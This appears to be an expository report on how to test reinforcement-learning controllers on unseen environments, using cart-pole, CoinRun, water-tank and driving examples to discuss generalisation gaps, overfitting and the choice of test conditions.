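# Testing learned controllers on environments they were not trained on

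## What a test on unseen environments checks

A learned controller is a program that runs a physical system, such as a car, a robot arm or a building's heating, using a rule it learned from practice or recorded examples. Many controllers come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its rule to get more of it. Practice on real machines is slow and can damage them, so most of it happens in a simulator, a program that computes how the system would respond to each action.

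The real road, building or patient that a controller is used on will differ from the simulated one it was trained on. A test on unseen environments measures how much worse the controller performs because of such differences. The testers freeze the controller, so that nobody may change it further, and then run it in versions of the task that it was not trained on.

### One task: the cart and the pole

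The cart-pole is a standard practice problem in the field. A pole is hinged to a cart that runs along a frictionless track, and at every time step the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling over. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) uses a version in which each step with the pole upright earns a reward of 1. Each run, called an episode, ends after 200 steps, or earlier if the pole tilts too far. It counts as a success if the pole stays up for at least 195 steps.

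The learned rule is called the policy. In cart-pole, it takes four numbers (the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing) and outputs a push to the left or right, or a probability for each. Everything outside the policy is the environment.

Researchers usually describe an environment as a Markov decision process. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list its five parts: the possible states, the possible actions, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on the earlier history. A policy's score is the sum of the rewards in an episode, which for cart-pole cannot exceed 200. The goal of training is to find the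 policy with the highest expected score, meaning the average over all the chance involved.

A longer pole moves differently under the same push. This changes the transition function, so the environment is technically a different Markov decision process, even though the policy still receives four numbers and chooses between two pushes.

### Families of environments and the generalisation gap

Packer and colleagues vary the push force (10 by default), the pole length (0.5) and the pole mass (0.1). In what they call the random version, each episode starts with new values drawn uniformly from 5 to 15 for the force, 0.25 to 0.75 for the length and 0.05 to 0.5 for the mass. This is a family of environments, meaning a set of parameter values together with a probability distribution over it. Researchers call one setting of the parameters a context, and it stays fixed for a whole episode. A context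 can also be the seed number from which a program generates a map.

Training and testing can now use different distributions over the same family. Write J(π, c) for the expected score of policy π in context c, P for the distribution of contexts in training and Q for the distribution in the test. The generalisation gap is the difference between two averages:

gap(π) = E_P[J(π, c)] − E_Q[J(π, c)]

E_P stands for the average over contexts weighted by their probabilities under P, and E_Q for the same under Q.

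Suppose a hypothetical cart-pole policy is trained equally on two pole lengths, 0.4 and 0.6, and scores 200 on the first and 190 on the second. Its expected training score is 195. The test family has three lengths: 0.3 with probability 0.25, 0.5 with probability 0.5, and 0.7 with probability 0.25. The policy scores 120, 196 and 80 on them, so its expected test score is 30 + 98 + 20 = 148. The gap between the expected training and test scores is 47.

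The single figure doesn't show that the policy handles the 0.5 pole well and that the whole loss comes from the shortest and longest poles. The gap also depends on how common the tester judges each pole length to be. If a tester gave the three lengths probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the same policy would have an expected test score of 95.6 and a gap of 99.4.

A small gap between training and test scores does not by itself show that a policy is good, as Kirk and colleagues point out. A policy that pushes at random drops the pole in every context, so its gap is about zero. A mediocre policy can even have a negative gap if the test contexts happen to be easier than the training ones. Kirk and colleagues advise looking at the test score first and treating the gap as a supplement.

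### Held out, out of distribution, released later

People often call a test environment "new" or "unseen" without saying in what sense. It may be held out, meaning the policy did not train on it. It may be out-of-distribution, meaning it lies outside the range or kind of conditions in training. Or it may have appeared only after training ended. A demanding test often combines all three, but an environment can easily have only some of these properties.

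In the invented example, the 0.5 pole is held out because the policy practised only on 0.4 and 0.6. But it is hardly outside the training conditions, since it lies between the two, and the designers may have known about it for years. If a competition organiser publishes a new test cart the week after training ends, and its pole measures 0.4, the cart is new but the policy has already practised on a pole of that size.

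Finding an example that is out-of-distribution but uses neither a held-out nor a new environment takes more care, partly because "out-of-distribution" has no settled meaning in reinforcement learning. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, found no consensus among earlier studies and proposed two kinds. In environment-based cases, the transition function changes, for instance through different friction or gravity. In state-based cases, the policy reaches a state it seldom met in training, which can happen even in the training environment. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) produced state-based cases on purpose by taking policies trained with many standard algorithms and starting them from the middle of other policies' successful runs, in the same simulated environment they were trained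 in. Failure rates were unexpectedly high.

Results depend heavily on how far the test goes outside the training conditions. Packer and colleagues tested PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on six control tasks. It succeeded in 78% of episodes when training and testing both used the fixed default environment, and in 71% when both drew from the moderate random ranges. Its combined success rate in tests that went beyond the training conditions was 48%. Results varied widely by task and algorithm. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, PPO's three figures were 86%, 40% and 10%, while another algorithm, A2C, scored 94% on cart-pole outside its training conditions.

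A late release date does not affect an environment's difficulty, but it is evidence that nobody could have adjusted the policy to the environment's details, because the environment did not exist when the policy was trained.

### Two meanings of "validation"

In machine learning, a validation set is data kept out of training that the designer uses repeatedly during development to choose between models or settings. Engineers of safety-critical systems use "validation" to mean checking that a system does its job in the conditions it is meant for. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, uses the word in this second sense. Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety*, an interview with Kochenderfer, discusses how to establish that an AI system reaches the guaranteed level of performance and reliability required of it.

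From here on, this report uses "validation" in the engineering sense. A policy learns from training environments. Tuning environments, called the "validation set" in machine learning, are kept out of training but still influence how the policy is chosen or adjusted. Sealed test environments are those that neither the policy nor its designers encounter before the freeze.

Tuning and test environments need to be separate because choosing the configuration that scores best is a way of fitting to the environments used for tuning. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues compared three types of learning program. They tried 3,024 configurations of each type on a fixed set of 25 tuning environments, then ran the best configuration of each on 100 new environments. The best of 3,024 configurations will owe some of its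 lead to luck on the 25 tuning environments, and only the scores on the 100 new ones are free of that bias.

### Why training scores mislead

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the traditional reinforcement-learning problem assumes identical training and testing environments. A high training score then shows that the policy does well where it had as much practice as it needed. The policy might have learned the task or just the particular examples, and the score alone does not show which.

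In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained policies to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 simulated mazes. Training scores reached the maximum in every case, but scores on unseen mazes varied drastically, and policies trained on only 10 mazes did badly. The experimenters then reversed the objects' values in randomly chosen mazes, so that there was no general rule to learn. Policies trained on few mazes still got nearly perfect training scores by memorising which objects were good in each maze. Two common precautions, random starting positions and randomly repeated actions, did not reliably prevent or even detect overfitting.

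The same paper gives an older and starker example, a program called Brute that searches for fixed sequences of button presses without using the screen image. Brute outscored the best learning method of its day on 45 of 55 Atari games.

Controllers trained in simulators are prone to overfitting. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) explain in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* that a simulator is a finite, deterministic program whose only source of variety is a random seed, and that enough training can exhaust this variety. In their cart-pole experiments, overfitting also depended heavily on the inputs. Policies clearly overfit when they had to work from the pixels of a screen image, but not when they received the four numbers that describe the state of the cart and pole.

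Whiteson and colleagues had already distinguished two kinds of overfitting. One of them, data overfitting, occurs when the learned function fits a particular sample of data so closely that it fails on fresh data from the same environment. They thought this was a minor danger in reinforcement learning, because a simulator can supply fresh data for every evaluation. The maze results, seven years later, suggest that they underestimated the danger, at least when training uses a limited set of levels.

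Environment overfitting, the main concern of Whiteson and colleagues, comes from how designers tune their algorithms. The designer picks a learning rate, a way of representing the state and some starting values, runs the simulator, keeps whatever scores better and repeats. Each round adds a little more knowledge of the evaluation environment to the design, and the result may do poorly in other environments for which it was intended. In supervised learning, where programs learn from a fixed set of labelled examples, the shortage of data limits how many rounds are useful. A simulator removes that limit, so by the time of the official test, the designer may have no uncertainty left about what the test will contain. In the extreme case, a "learning algorithm" for Mountain Car, a benchmark about driving a car up a hill, could simply contain the best policy from the start and beat every program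 that really learns. Whiteson and colleagues thought the bias was mostly unintentional.

A cart-pole controller designed for poles between 0.4 and 0.6 has not overfitted just because it fails on a pole of 2.0. Whiteson and colleagues call this specialisation fitting, and use "overfitting" only when gains on the evaluation make performance worse under the conditions the designer intended. The tester therefore has to specify those conditions. Whiteson and colleagues do so by defining a family of environments with a distribution, then scoring each program on fresh draws from it. The family can be public (their "open" design) or hidden (their "secret" one). In one of their examples, a simulated helicopter has to hover in a different, unknown wind on each trial. Their programs kept learning during the test, which a frozen policy cannot do, but the argument also applies to frozen policies because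 a designer can tune one to a known environment just as easily.

Researchers have been slow to give up this habit. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022), which covers tasks where several learned policies cooperate, repeated the 2011 remedy and noted that researchers still commonly tested on the exact map used in training. As recently as April 2026, the position paper *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* argued that relying on "perfect" environments was holding the field back.

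### How a small error leads to unfamiliar states

A controller works in a closed loop, where each action changes the state and the new state is the input for the next action. One error can therefore affect later actions, whereas a program that labels photographs can get one wrong without affecting the next. Suppose the pole is heavier than in training and the policy pushes slightly too weakly. The pole now leans a little further than it ever did in training. The policy had little or no training at that angle, so its next push may be worse and may lead to a state even less like those it was trained on.

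Controllers trained by imitation copy an expert's recorded actions and get no practice of their own. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that their errors can grow quickly even in stable systems, where disturbances die away quickly. In some of these systems, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes larger errors in operation than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. At an invented growth rate of 5% a step, for example, a deviation would be about 130 times as large after 100 steps.

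The proof uses two systems that cannot be distinguished using the expert's recordings. A policy that copies the expert closely enough to do well on the recordings will destabilise one of the two. In a simulation of such a system, every learned policy tested led to larger long-run errors than sending no control signal. However, errors grow far more slowly when actions are discrete choices, as in a board game, and plain imitation can work well if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of states.

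Policies trained by reinforcement learning at least practise in states that their own mistakes lead to. This helps, but the relay experiment shows that it doesn't help consistently. *LaWanle* (2026), a driving study, suggests how much such practice can improve a policy. Its policy began as the lane-keeping model of openpilot, a driver-assistance system, which was not designed for turns at junctions. On 57 simulated turns, the original model passed 19.0% of the time. An offline stage of training raised this to 50.9%, and a closed-loop stage, in which the policy drove and learned from the states it reached, raised it to 75.9%. Pass rates on two other benchmarks also rose at each stage, reaching 56.4% and 46.6%. The study attributes the transferable part of the skill to what the policy learned from the states it reached in its own driving.

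*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026), a study of a learned emergency manoeuvre for cars, observes that when a policy fails on a surface or from a starting state it wasn't tuned for, nothing has malfunctioned, so neither a fault analysis nor the training score detects the failure.

### CoinRun and the split between training and test levels

For a long time, the main benchmarks in reinforcement learning had no separate test set. CoinRun, a simple video game from OpenAI, was an influential attempt to supply one. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built it in 2018 and described it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A program generates each level from a seed number. A character starts at the far left, a coin lies at the far right, and obstacles lie in between. The only reward is for reaching the coin.

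The experimenters trained each policy for 256 million steps on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels or on an unlimited set. They then froze the policies and tested them on levels that had not come up in training. They did this with two image-processing networks, the small Nature-CNN and the deeper IMPALA-CNN. Scores are out of 100, averaged over five repetitions, and the gap is the training score minus the test score.

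| Training levels | Nature-CNN: training | Test | Gap | IMPALA-CNN: training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 32.66 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.81 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 27.31 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.91 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 11.83 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.83 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 1.66 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.27 |
| No limit | 90.87 | 90.04 | 0.83 | 98.11 | 98.29 | −0.18 |

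For each network, choosing the policy with the highest training score would have selected the one trained on 100 levels, which did worst on new levels. The deeper network needed far fewer training levels to close the gap between training and test scores. All the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so they were held out but not out-of-distribution. The table therefore shows how well the policies handled new levels of the same kind.

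The split has since become routine. CoinRun is now one of sixteen games in the ProcGen suite, and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes it as standard to train on the first 200 levels of each game and test on other levels.

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that every gap between training and held-out scores needs the score of a random policy beside it. His CoinRun policies, trained with a much smaller budget than in the original study, had a gap of only 0.02 because they were not very good on either set of levels. They scored 5.72 on held-out levels, where random play scored 3.28. In another game, heist, a longer training run with a different configuration reached a training score of 6.94, well above chance, but its held-out score of 3.00 was slightly below the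 3.15 from random play.

Keshari found that a policy's test score can depend heavily on how it chooses actions. A policy that outputs probabilities can either sample from them or always take the most likely action. In the game Miner, the same trained policies scored 5.93 on held-out levels when they sampled and 0.60 when they took the most likely action, which is worse than random play at 1.17. Freezing a policy for testing therefore has to include fixing the rule for choosing actions as well as the trained network.

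### What a pass and a fail allow one to infer

If a frozen cart-pole policy passes on 50 settings drawn at random from stated ranges of force, length and mass, it will probably pass on most other settings drawn at random from those ranges. How confident the tester can be depends on the number of trials. The inference is weaker if the tester picked the 50 settings by hand, because they may not resemble the other settings in those ranges.

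Passing the test does not by itself show that the controller will work with a pole twice as long as any in the test, or on a real cart with a worn wheel. However well the test is designed, drawing either conclusion requires an assumption about how the new conditions relate to the tested ones, for instance that performance changes gradually with pole length. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) makes the corresponding point about training, that generalising from a handful of contexts is impossible without enough structure or prior information.

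A single failure can refute the claim that a policy handles every setting in the family, although no number of sampled passes could prove it. The failure refutes the claim only if the setting is solvable. No controller can balance a pole that is too heavy for the cart's motor, so the tester needs a solvability check, such as a reference controller that succeeds in the same setting. Even then, the result shows only that this policy failed in this simulated setting. It doesn't show whether the cause was the changed physics, a state the policy had never met or a mistake in the simulator, or whether a second policy from the same training method would also have failed.

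## Choosing which conditions to change

A test covers only the differences that testers thought to include, so they begin by listing what could differ between training and use. They then have to choose from the list, because there are always more combinations than they can run.

### What can differ

A hypothetical water tank is 2 metres tall. A pump fills it, and users downstream draw water from it. A policy trained in a simulator reads a level gauge every second and switches the pump on or off. The policy has learned to stop the pump when the gauge reads 1.7 metres.

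*Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) divides a control system into sensing, actuation and the machine's dynamics, and treats the starting state separately. All four can change between training and use.

The dynamics change if engineers fit a stronger pump. The same command now brings in more water, but the policy still sends commands that suited the old pump. A worn motor, a heavier load or different friction can have the same effect on a robot. The starting state changes if someone switches the controller on after a repair with the tank at 1.9 metres. If every training episode began with a nearly empty tank, the policy has not been trained at that level and may well turn the pump on. A change in sensing is harder to notice. The gauge might lag behind the true level or read 10 centimetres low, and the policy then sends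 commands that suit the wrong water level.

Disturbances are unpredictable changes from outside, such as users opening and closing taps. A policy trained with steady demand may switch the pump on or off at every small change and wear it out. Zhao and colleagues distinguish this noise, which varies from one time step to the next, from lasting differences such as a new pump. Some changes fall between the two, for example when demand stops halfway through a run. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) notes that most research holds such conditions fixed for a whole episode. In its experiments, policies trained with changing conditions generalised better, even though they did not visit a wider range of states.

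The layout, the other agents and the rules of the task can also change. A new layout, such as a second tank on the same pipe or a different map for a mobile robot, can cause a policy that has memorised one arrangement to fail. A neighbouring controller may start filling its own tank from the same main, and it may react to what the first controller does. An operator may change the rules by lowering the target to 1.4 metres, and a policy with no input for the target will keep filling to 1.7 metres. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* lists uncertain observations, the roles of other agents and resource budgets among the conditions that the field still lacks a principled way to handle.

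### From a possible harm to a test parameter

A list like this could go on indefinitely, so safety engineers shorten it by starting from the harm and working back to the conditions that could cause it. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* does this with four questions, in an order taken from System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that describes hazards as unsafe control actions. How could the system break a physical limit or requirement? Which measured quantity would reveal it? Which control decision would cause it? Which condition makes that decision more likely? That condition becomes a test parameter. The term for it in ISO 21448, a car-safety standard about systems that perform badly without any fault, is "triggering condition".

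For the water tank, the harm is an overflow, and the limit is the 2-metre rim. The quantity to measure is the highest level in each run. The control decision that causes an overflow is stopping the pump too late. To find the conditions that make this likely, some arithmetic helps. Suppose the tank has a floor area of 1 square metre, the pump delivers 40 litres a second and users draw 20. The level then rises by 2 centimetres a second. If the gauge lags by 2 seconds, the true level is 4 centimetres above the reading when the policy stops the pump. In general,

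overshoot = rate of rise × gauge lag

So the tester should vary the gauge lag and the demand from users, which determines how fast the level rises, but can leave the colour of the tank unchanged. The conditions to vary depend on the harm. If the concern is wearing out the pump, the unsafe action is rapid switching, so the tester should vary the noise in the gauge.

A condition that should make no difference is also worth including. For example, the stunt study varies the time of day, even though its controller doesn't use light. If the results change anyway, something is wrong with the test.

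The method finds only failures that the analyst's model of the system can represent. The stunt study acknowledges that its list leaves out actuator faults and sensing errors, because the vehicle model it is based on cannot represent them.

A parameter can be relevant in principle but make little difference in the test. Varying the gauge lag is pointless if every run ends before the tank is nearly full. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grid world with a hidden wind. The wind has little effect on an agent moving along the downwind wall, because the wall stops it from drifting. An agent in the open does drift, but its position soon reveals the wind.

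One study measured how much knowing the wind would improve a prediction of the agent's next position. The improvement was 0.871 nats (a unit of information) when averaged evenly over the open grid, and 0.620 when weighted by the places a randomly moving agent visited. It fell to 0.077 after accounting for what the agent's position already revealed about the wind. Moving the agent to a random place every ten steps raised this last figure to 0.411, whereas widening a parameter's range is not a reliable way to raise it.

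A policy can cope with many winds in such a grid without being able to work out a hidden wind from experience, because the task hardly requires it. Smirnov and colleagues used random actions and trained no policies, so a tester would have to repeat the measurement with the policy under test.

### Inside and outside the training range

After choosing a parameter, the tester chooses which values to test. Interpolation means testing on values within the policy's training range, and extrapolation means testing on values outside it. The 2018 study by Packer and colleagues was an early attempt to measure both in a standard way.

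Packer and colleagues gave each of their six tasks three versions. The default version fixes the parameters, the random version draws them from a range, and the extreme version draws them from two bands, one below that range and one above it. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, joint friction is 0.8 in the default version, between 0.5 and 1.1 in the random version, and either 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 in the extreme version. The robot's power and the density of its torso vary in the same way. The researchers picked the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the default version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one.

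They trained policies on each version for 15,000 episodes and tested them on all three, which gives nine pairings. The interpolation score is the success rate when both training and testing use the random version. The extrapolation score is the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) of the success rates for three pairings, listed with the training version first: default to random, default to extreme, and random to extreme. The geometric mean falls sharply if any one rate is very low. Success rates of 90%, 90% and 10% have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%.

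The study compared two ordinary algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two schemes meant to improve generalisation, EPOpt and RL². EPOpt concentrates training on the episodes with the lowest rewards. RL² uses a recurrent network to give the policy a memory, so that it can adapt to the environment it is in. The other policies used a simpler feed-forward network. The scores below are percentages of successful episodes, averaged over the six tasks.

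| Method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Plain A2C extrapolated best. EPOpt helped PPO, mainly on tasks with continuous actions, but A2C with EPOpt mostly failed to learn even the default tasks. These results for 2018 algorithms are weak evidence about today's, but separating default, in-range and out-of-range scores is still useful.

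The extreme version of the protocol sets every parameter outside its usual range at once, so it never tests a controller on a hopper with unusual friction but an ordinary body.

Newer designs keep the three scores separate. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) draws 20 settings for training, 20 for testing inside the range and 20 for testing outside it. It runs each policy ten times per setting and repeats training with ten random seeds. Because training uses only 20 settings, the in-range test can show whether the policy learned to handle the whole range or just those 20. Its benchmark centres on inverted actuators, where a command has the opposite of its usual effect. Interpolation helps little there because no ordinary setting lies halfway between a motor that turns forwards and one that turns backwards.

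### Changing a rule, an image or a map

Many of the conditions listed above aren't numerical. Three studies from 2026 each change one of these and keep most other things constant.

*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) changes a hidden rule. The environment is a strip of 32 cells, each 0 or 1. At every step the policy flips one cell, and then the rule updates each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. The goal is to turn every cell to 0 within 32 steps. The policy sees the same strip and has the same actions in training and testing, but the test uses rules that were not used in training.

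Seven learning methods, each trained 20 times, succeeded in 6.2% to 8.2% of episodes on training rules and 3.6% to 5.6% on new ones. Each method succeeded 30% to 42% less often on the new rules. As a reference point for these low scores, Pan also ran a planner that knew the rule and compared 512 possible eight-step action sequences before each move. It succeeded in 18.7% of episodes. On a smaller strip of 16 cells, the goal was reachable under every rule.

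A controller that kept a running estimate of which rule was in force did much better, but it also scored lower on new rules (20.2%) than on training rules (27.3%). Some of the drop may come from the difficulty of the test rules rather than their unfamiliarity. Of the 30 test rules, 22 were chaotic, meaning they produce irregular patterns, and even policies trained on a single chaotic rule never reached the goal.

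*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) changes only what the policy sees in a simple running-and-jumping game. It has 34 pairs of settings. The two settings in each pair have the same physics and reward, and differ in only one visual parameter, such as the background or the brightness.

This allows a clean inference. Write O_v(o | s) for the probability that visual setting v displays image o when the game is in state s, and π(a | o) for the probability that the policy chooses action a on seeing that image. For a policy without memory, the probability of action a in state s is

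π_v(a | s) = Σ_o π(a | o) O_v(o | s)

The visual setting has no other direct effect, so any difference in score within a pair must come from the policy choosing different actions in the same states.

The experimenters trained a standard PPO policy from screen images, with ten repetitions per pair. Image filters, such as a change of hue, cut the success rate from 83% to 11%, a relative drop of 86.8%. Lighting effects cut it by 80.5%, a new layout colour by 62.8%, new backgrounds by 53.3%, distracting figures by 30.9% and a change in the character's appearance by 21.1%. Under filters the character still covered only 11.7% less distance than before, so a tester who looked only at forward motion would have missed the failure.

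Averages also obscure large differences between conditions. A policy trained on a black background almost always failed on a noisy one, while policies trained on three background pictures performed just as well on a different picture. The true losses may be somewhat larger than reported, because Cherepanov and colleagues recorded each policy's best score from any point in training, including on the test setting.

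Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that holding out a few goal positions may test only interpolation, since a policy can often handle a new goal using its experience of nearby ones. Their benchmark instead changes the whole distribution of positions, favouring those near the centre of the map in training and those far from it in testing. Goals and obstacles appear with probability proportional to exp(−αd) in training and exp(αd) in testing, where d is the distance from the centre. With α = 0.5, a spot 4 units from the centre is about 0.14 times as likely as the centre in training and 7.4 times as likely in testing. The policy can't sense goals or obstacles directly, so it has to find them from the rewards and penalties it receives over several episodes, with its parameters frozen.

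Kwon and colleagues tested a "shield" that makes a policy less likely to take actions whose predicted future penalties exceed the remaining safety budget. On the reversed maps of a small grid world, a policy with the shield earned an average reward of 0.90, compared with 0.62 for the same kind of policy without it, and its average penalty was 0.87 instead of 1.66. In two robot navigation tasks, the shielded policy also earned more reward early on, but its penalties were higher in the first episodes and lower afterwards. The grid-world figures compare two policies on the reversed maps, so they don't measure how much worse either did because of the reversal.

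In the same study, the shield's worst result for reward came in a test inside the training range. The study included two running robots with new target speeds from within that range. The shield did well on one. On the other, it cut penalties by 81% but also lost 39% of the reward, the only such loss in the five tasks.

### Does distance from training predict failure?

A policy does not necessarily do worse the further a test lies from its training conditions, so a tester who tries a few distant variants cannot take the nearer ones for granted.

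Packer and colleagues found an exception on the hill-driving task Mountain Car, where PPO scored higher on extrapolation (90%) than on interpolation (84%). They suspected that the extreme version contained many easy settings, such as a light car with a strong push. A map of rewards across the settings supported this, showing that the policy did best where the push was strongest.

*Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow* (Jolotia and Pareek, 2026) provides a more direct check. It tests three models that predict power flows or the best generator settings for a given demand. The models do not control a grid, so their errors don't affect later inputs as a controller's would. The study compares them with the DC approximation, a standard simplified calculation that any useful model should beat.

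The study sorts unseen grids by five properties, including the number of connection points and loops. A grid is "near" if all five lie within the model's training range, and "edge" if any lies outside it but none by more than 25%. It is "far" if any lies further out, or if the grid belongs to a family that training did not include.

The sorting did not predict the errors well. The model LUMINA set generators five times as accurately as the DC approximation on a grid it had trained on, but its error was 17 times the approximation's on a near grid. GridSFM stayed close to its training accuracy on edge grids but failed on the far one, with ten times the approximation's error. GENCO, used without further training, was worse than the approximation on every grid, including a training grid. Jolotia and Pareek conclude that there is no simple trend, because two grids can share all five properties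 and still route power differently. The study covers only a handful of unseen grids, but one failure is enough to show that a model can do badly on a near grid.

Distance from the training conditions mattered when one physical quantity changed in a familiar grid. As the load on a 2,000-point grid rose towards the most it could carry, LUMINA's error went from 2.5 times lower than the approximation's to 16 times higher. In a test that lengthened certain lines in a smaller grid, a version of GENCO with extra training on that grid started out 7.6 times as accurate as the approximation. It lost this advantage when the lines were about five times their original length, and at ten times its error was more than twice the approximation's.

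A tester can order tests along a single scale, such as load or friction, by their distance from the training conditions, and look for the point where the controller starts to fail. Mountain Car shows that the tester needs to look both above and below the training values. For a new map or grid, the tester still needs to run the test, even with a summary of how similar it looks to those used in training.

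### One condition at a time, or several together

KAGE-Bench changes one condition at a time, which makes a failure easy to interpret. This approach also requires far fewer settings than testing every combination. With six conditions and four values for each, a tester needs 19 settings (the normal one and three alternatives per condition) instead of 4,096.

Changing one condition at a time can miss failures that occur only when two conditions change together. In the water tank, suppose the gauge lag can be 2 or 10 seconds, and users draw either 20 litres a second or nothing. With no users, the level rises by 4 centimetres a second instead of 2. The policy stops the pump at a reading of 1.7 metres in every case, and the table gives the level the water would reach in a tank with higher walls.

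| Gauge lag | Users draw 20 litres a second | Users draw nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1.74 m: pass | 1.78 m: pass |
| 10 seconds | 1.90 m: pass | 2.10 m: overflow |

A tester who starts from the top-left cell and changes one condition at a time sees three passes and misses the overflow. A controller that stopped the pump at a reading of 1.5 metres would avoid the overflow, peaking at 1.90 metres even in the worst case.

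*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* describes the problem in terms of the boundary between passing and failing settings. If the boundary runs parallel to the axes, each condition acts independently, and testing each one separately will find the boundary. Otherwise, only a sweep that varies the conditions together shows where the policy fails. The tester usually doesn't know the boundary's shape in advance, and so needs to run some joint tests.

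A reasonable compromise is to run the single changes first and then the combinations of lowest and highest values, which number 64 for six conditions. The tester should then try some random values between those extremes, because the extremes can be the easy cases, as they were on Mountain Car. When the controller fails on a combination, the tester can return the conditions to normal one by one. In the tank, restoring either the short lag or the usual demand prevents the overflow, so the gauge alone does not cause it.

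## Building new environments that are different but solvable

Once testers know which conditions to change, they can build environments that vary them by drawing new values for the simulator's parameters, generating layouts with a program, holding out whole maps or sites, or writing new kinds of events. Whichever method they choose, they also need evidence that a good controller could pass the test.

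### Four ways to make a variant

Drawing new parameter values is the easiest method, and it produced the cart-pole variants with longer poles and stronger pushes. Generating thousands of variants takes little more than computing time, and the tester can arrange them along a scale to find where the controller starts to fail. However, this method changes only what the simulator already has a parameter for. For example, if nobody programmed a leak into the simulated water tank, no combination of pump strength and gauge lag will produce one.

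A program can also generate whole layouts, as CoinRun does from seed numbers. This exposes policies that have memorised particular levels. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes families in which each environment is a small edit of a simpler one, such as an added obstacle. The paper uses this ordering for training, but a tester could use it to see how many edits a policy can handle. A generator can only combine the pieces its designers gave it, so a policy that passes on 10,000 generated levels may still fail on a new type of obstacle.

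Holding out a whole map or site shows whether a policy learned to drive or learned particular roads. A 2017 driving model listed in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) scored 86 on empty roads in its training town and 84 there in new weather, but only 40 in a new town. The NoCrash benchmark, from *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), tests policies in new weather, in a new town, and with both changes together.

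Leaving out individual recordings is not enough if other recordings cover the same street. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIMv1, a benchmark of recorded drives in four cities, lay within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained several models twice, once on the original training set and once on a set that left out whole districts. They tested both versions of each model on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on.

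The three models that use cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when they had not trained in the test districts. A baseline with no sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost 1.5 points. One model, DiffusionDrive, lost 6.9 points at places where an original training drive had passed in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. In a second experiment, two models trained without any Pittsburgh scenes lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. These models plan a path for a recorded scene but do not drive it, so their errors cannot build up as they would in a closed loop.

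A new map differs from the old ones in many ways at once, including its junctions, road widths and buildings, so when a controller fails there, testers cannot tell from the failure alone which difference caused it.

Writing a new kind of event takes the most work, partly because simulators may not handle unfamiliar objects correctly. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) considered 23 roadside objects for one set of driving scenes and kept 14. Of the nine rejected, two failed checks on the planned layout, and seven passed those checks but tipped over, rolled, sank or fell through the road once the simulated physics started. Written events can expose failures that changing existing parameters would not, but someone has to think of each event first.

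### Why a low score is ambiguous

If a variant is impossible, for example because the pole is too heavy for the cart's motor, failing on it is not evidence against the policy. Less extreme cases are harder to judge because a variant can be solvable and still be more difficult than anything in training.

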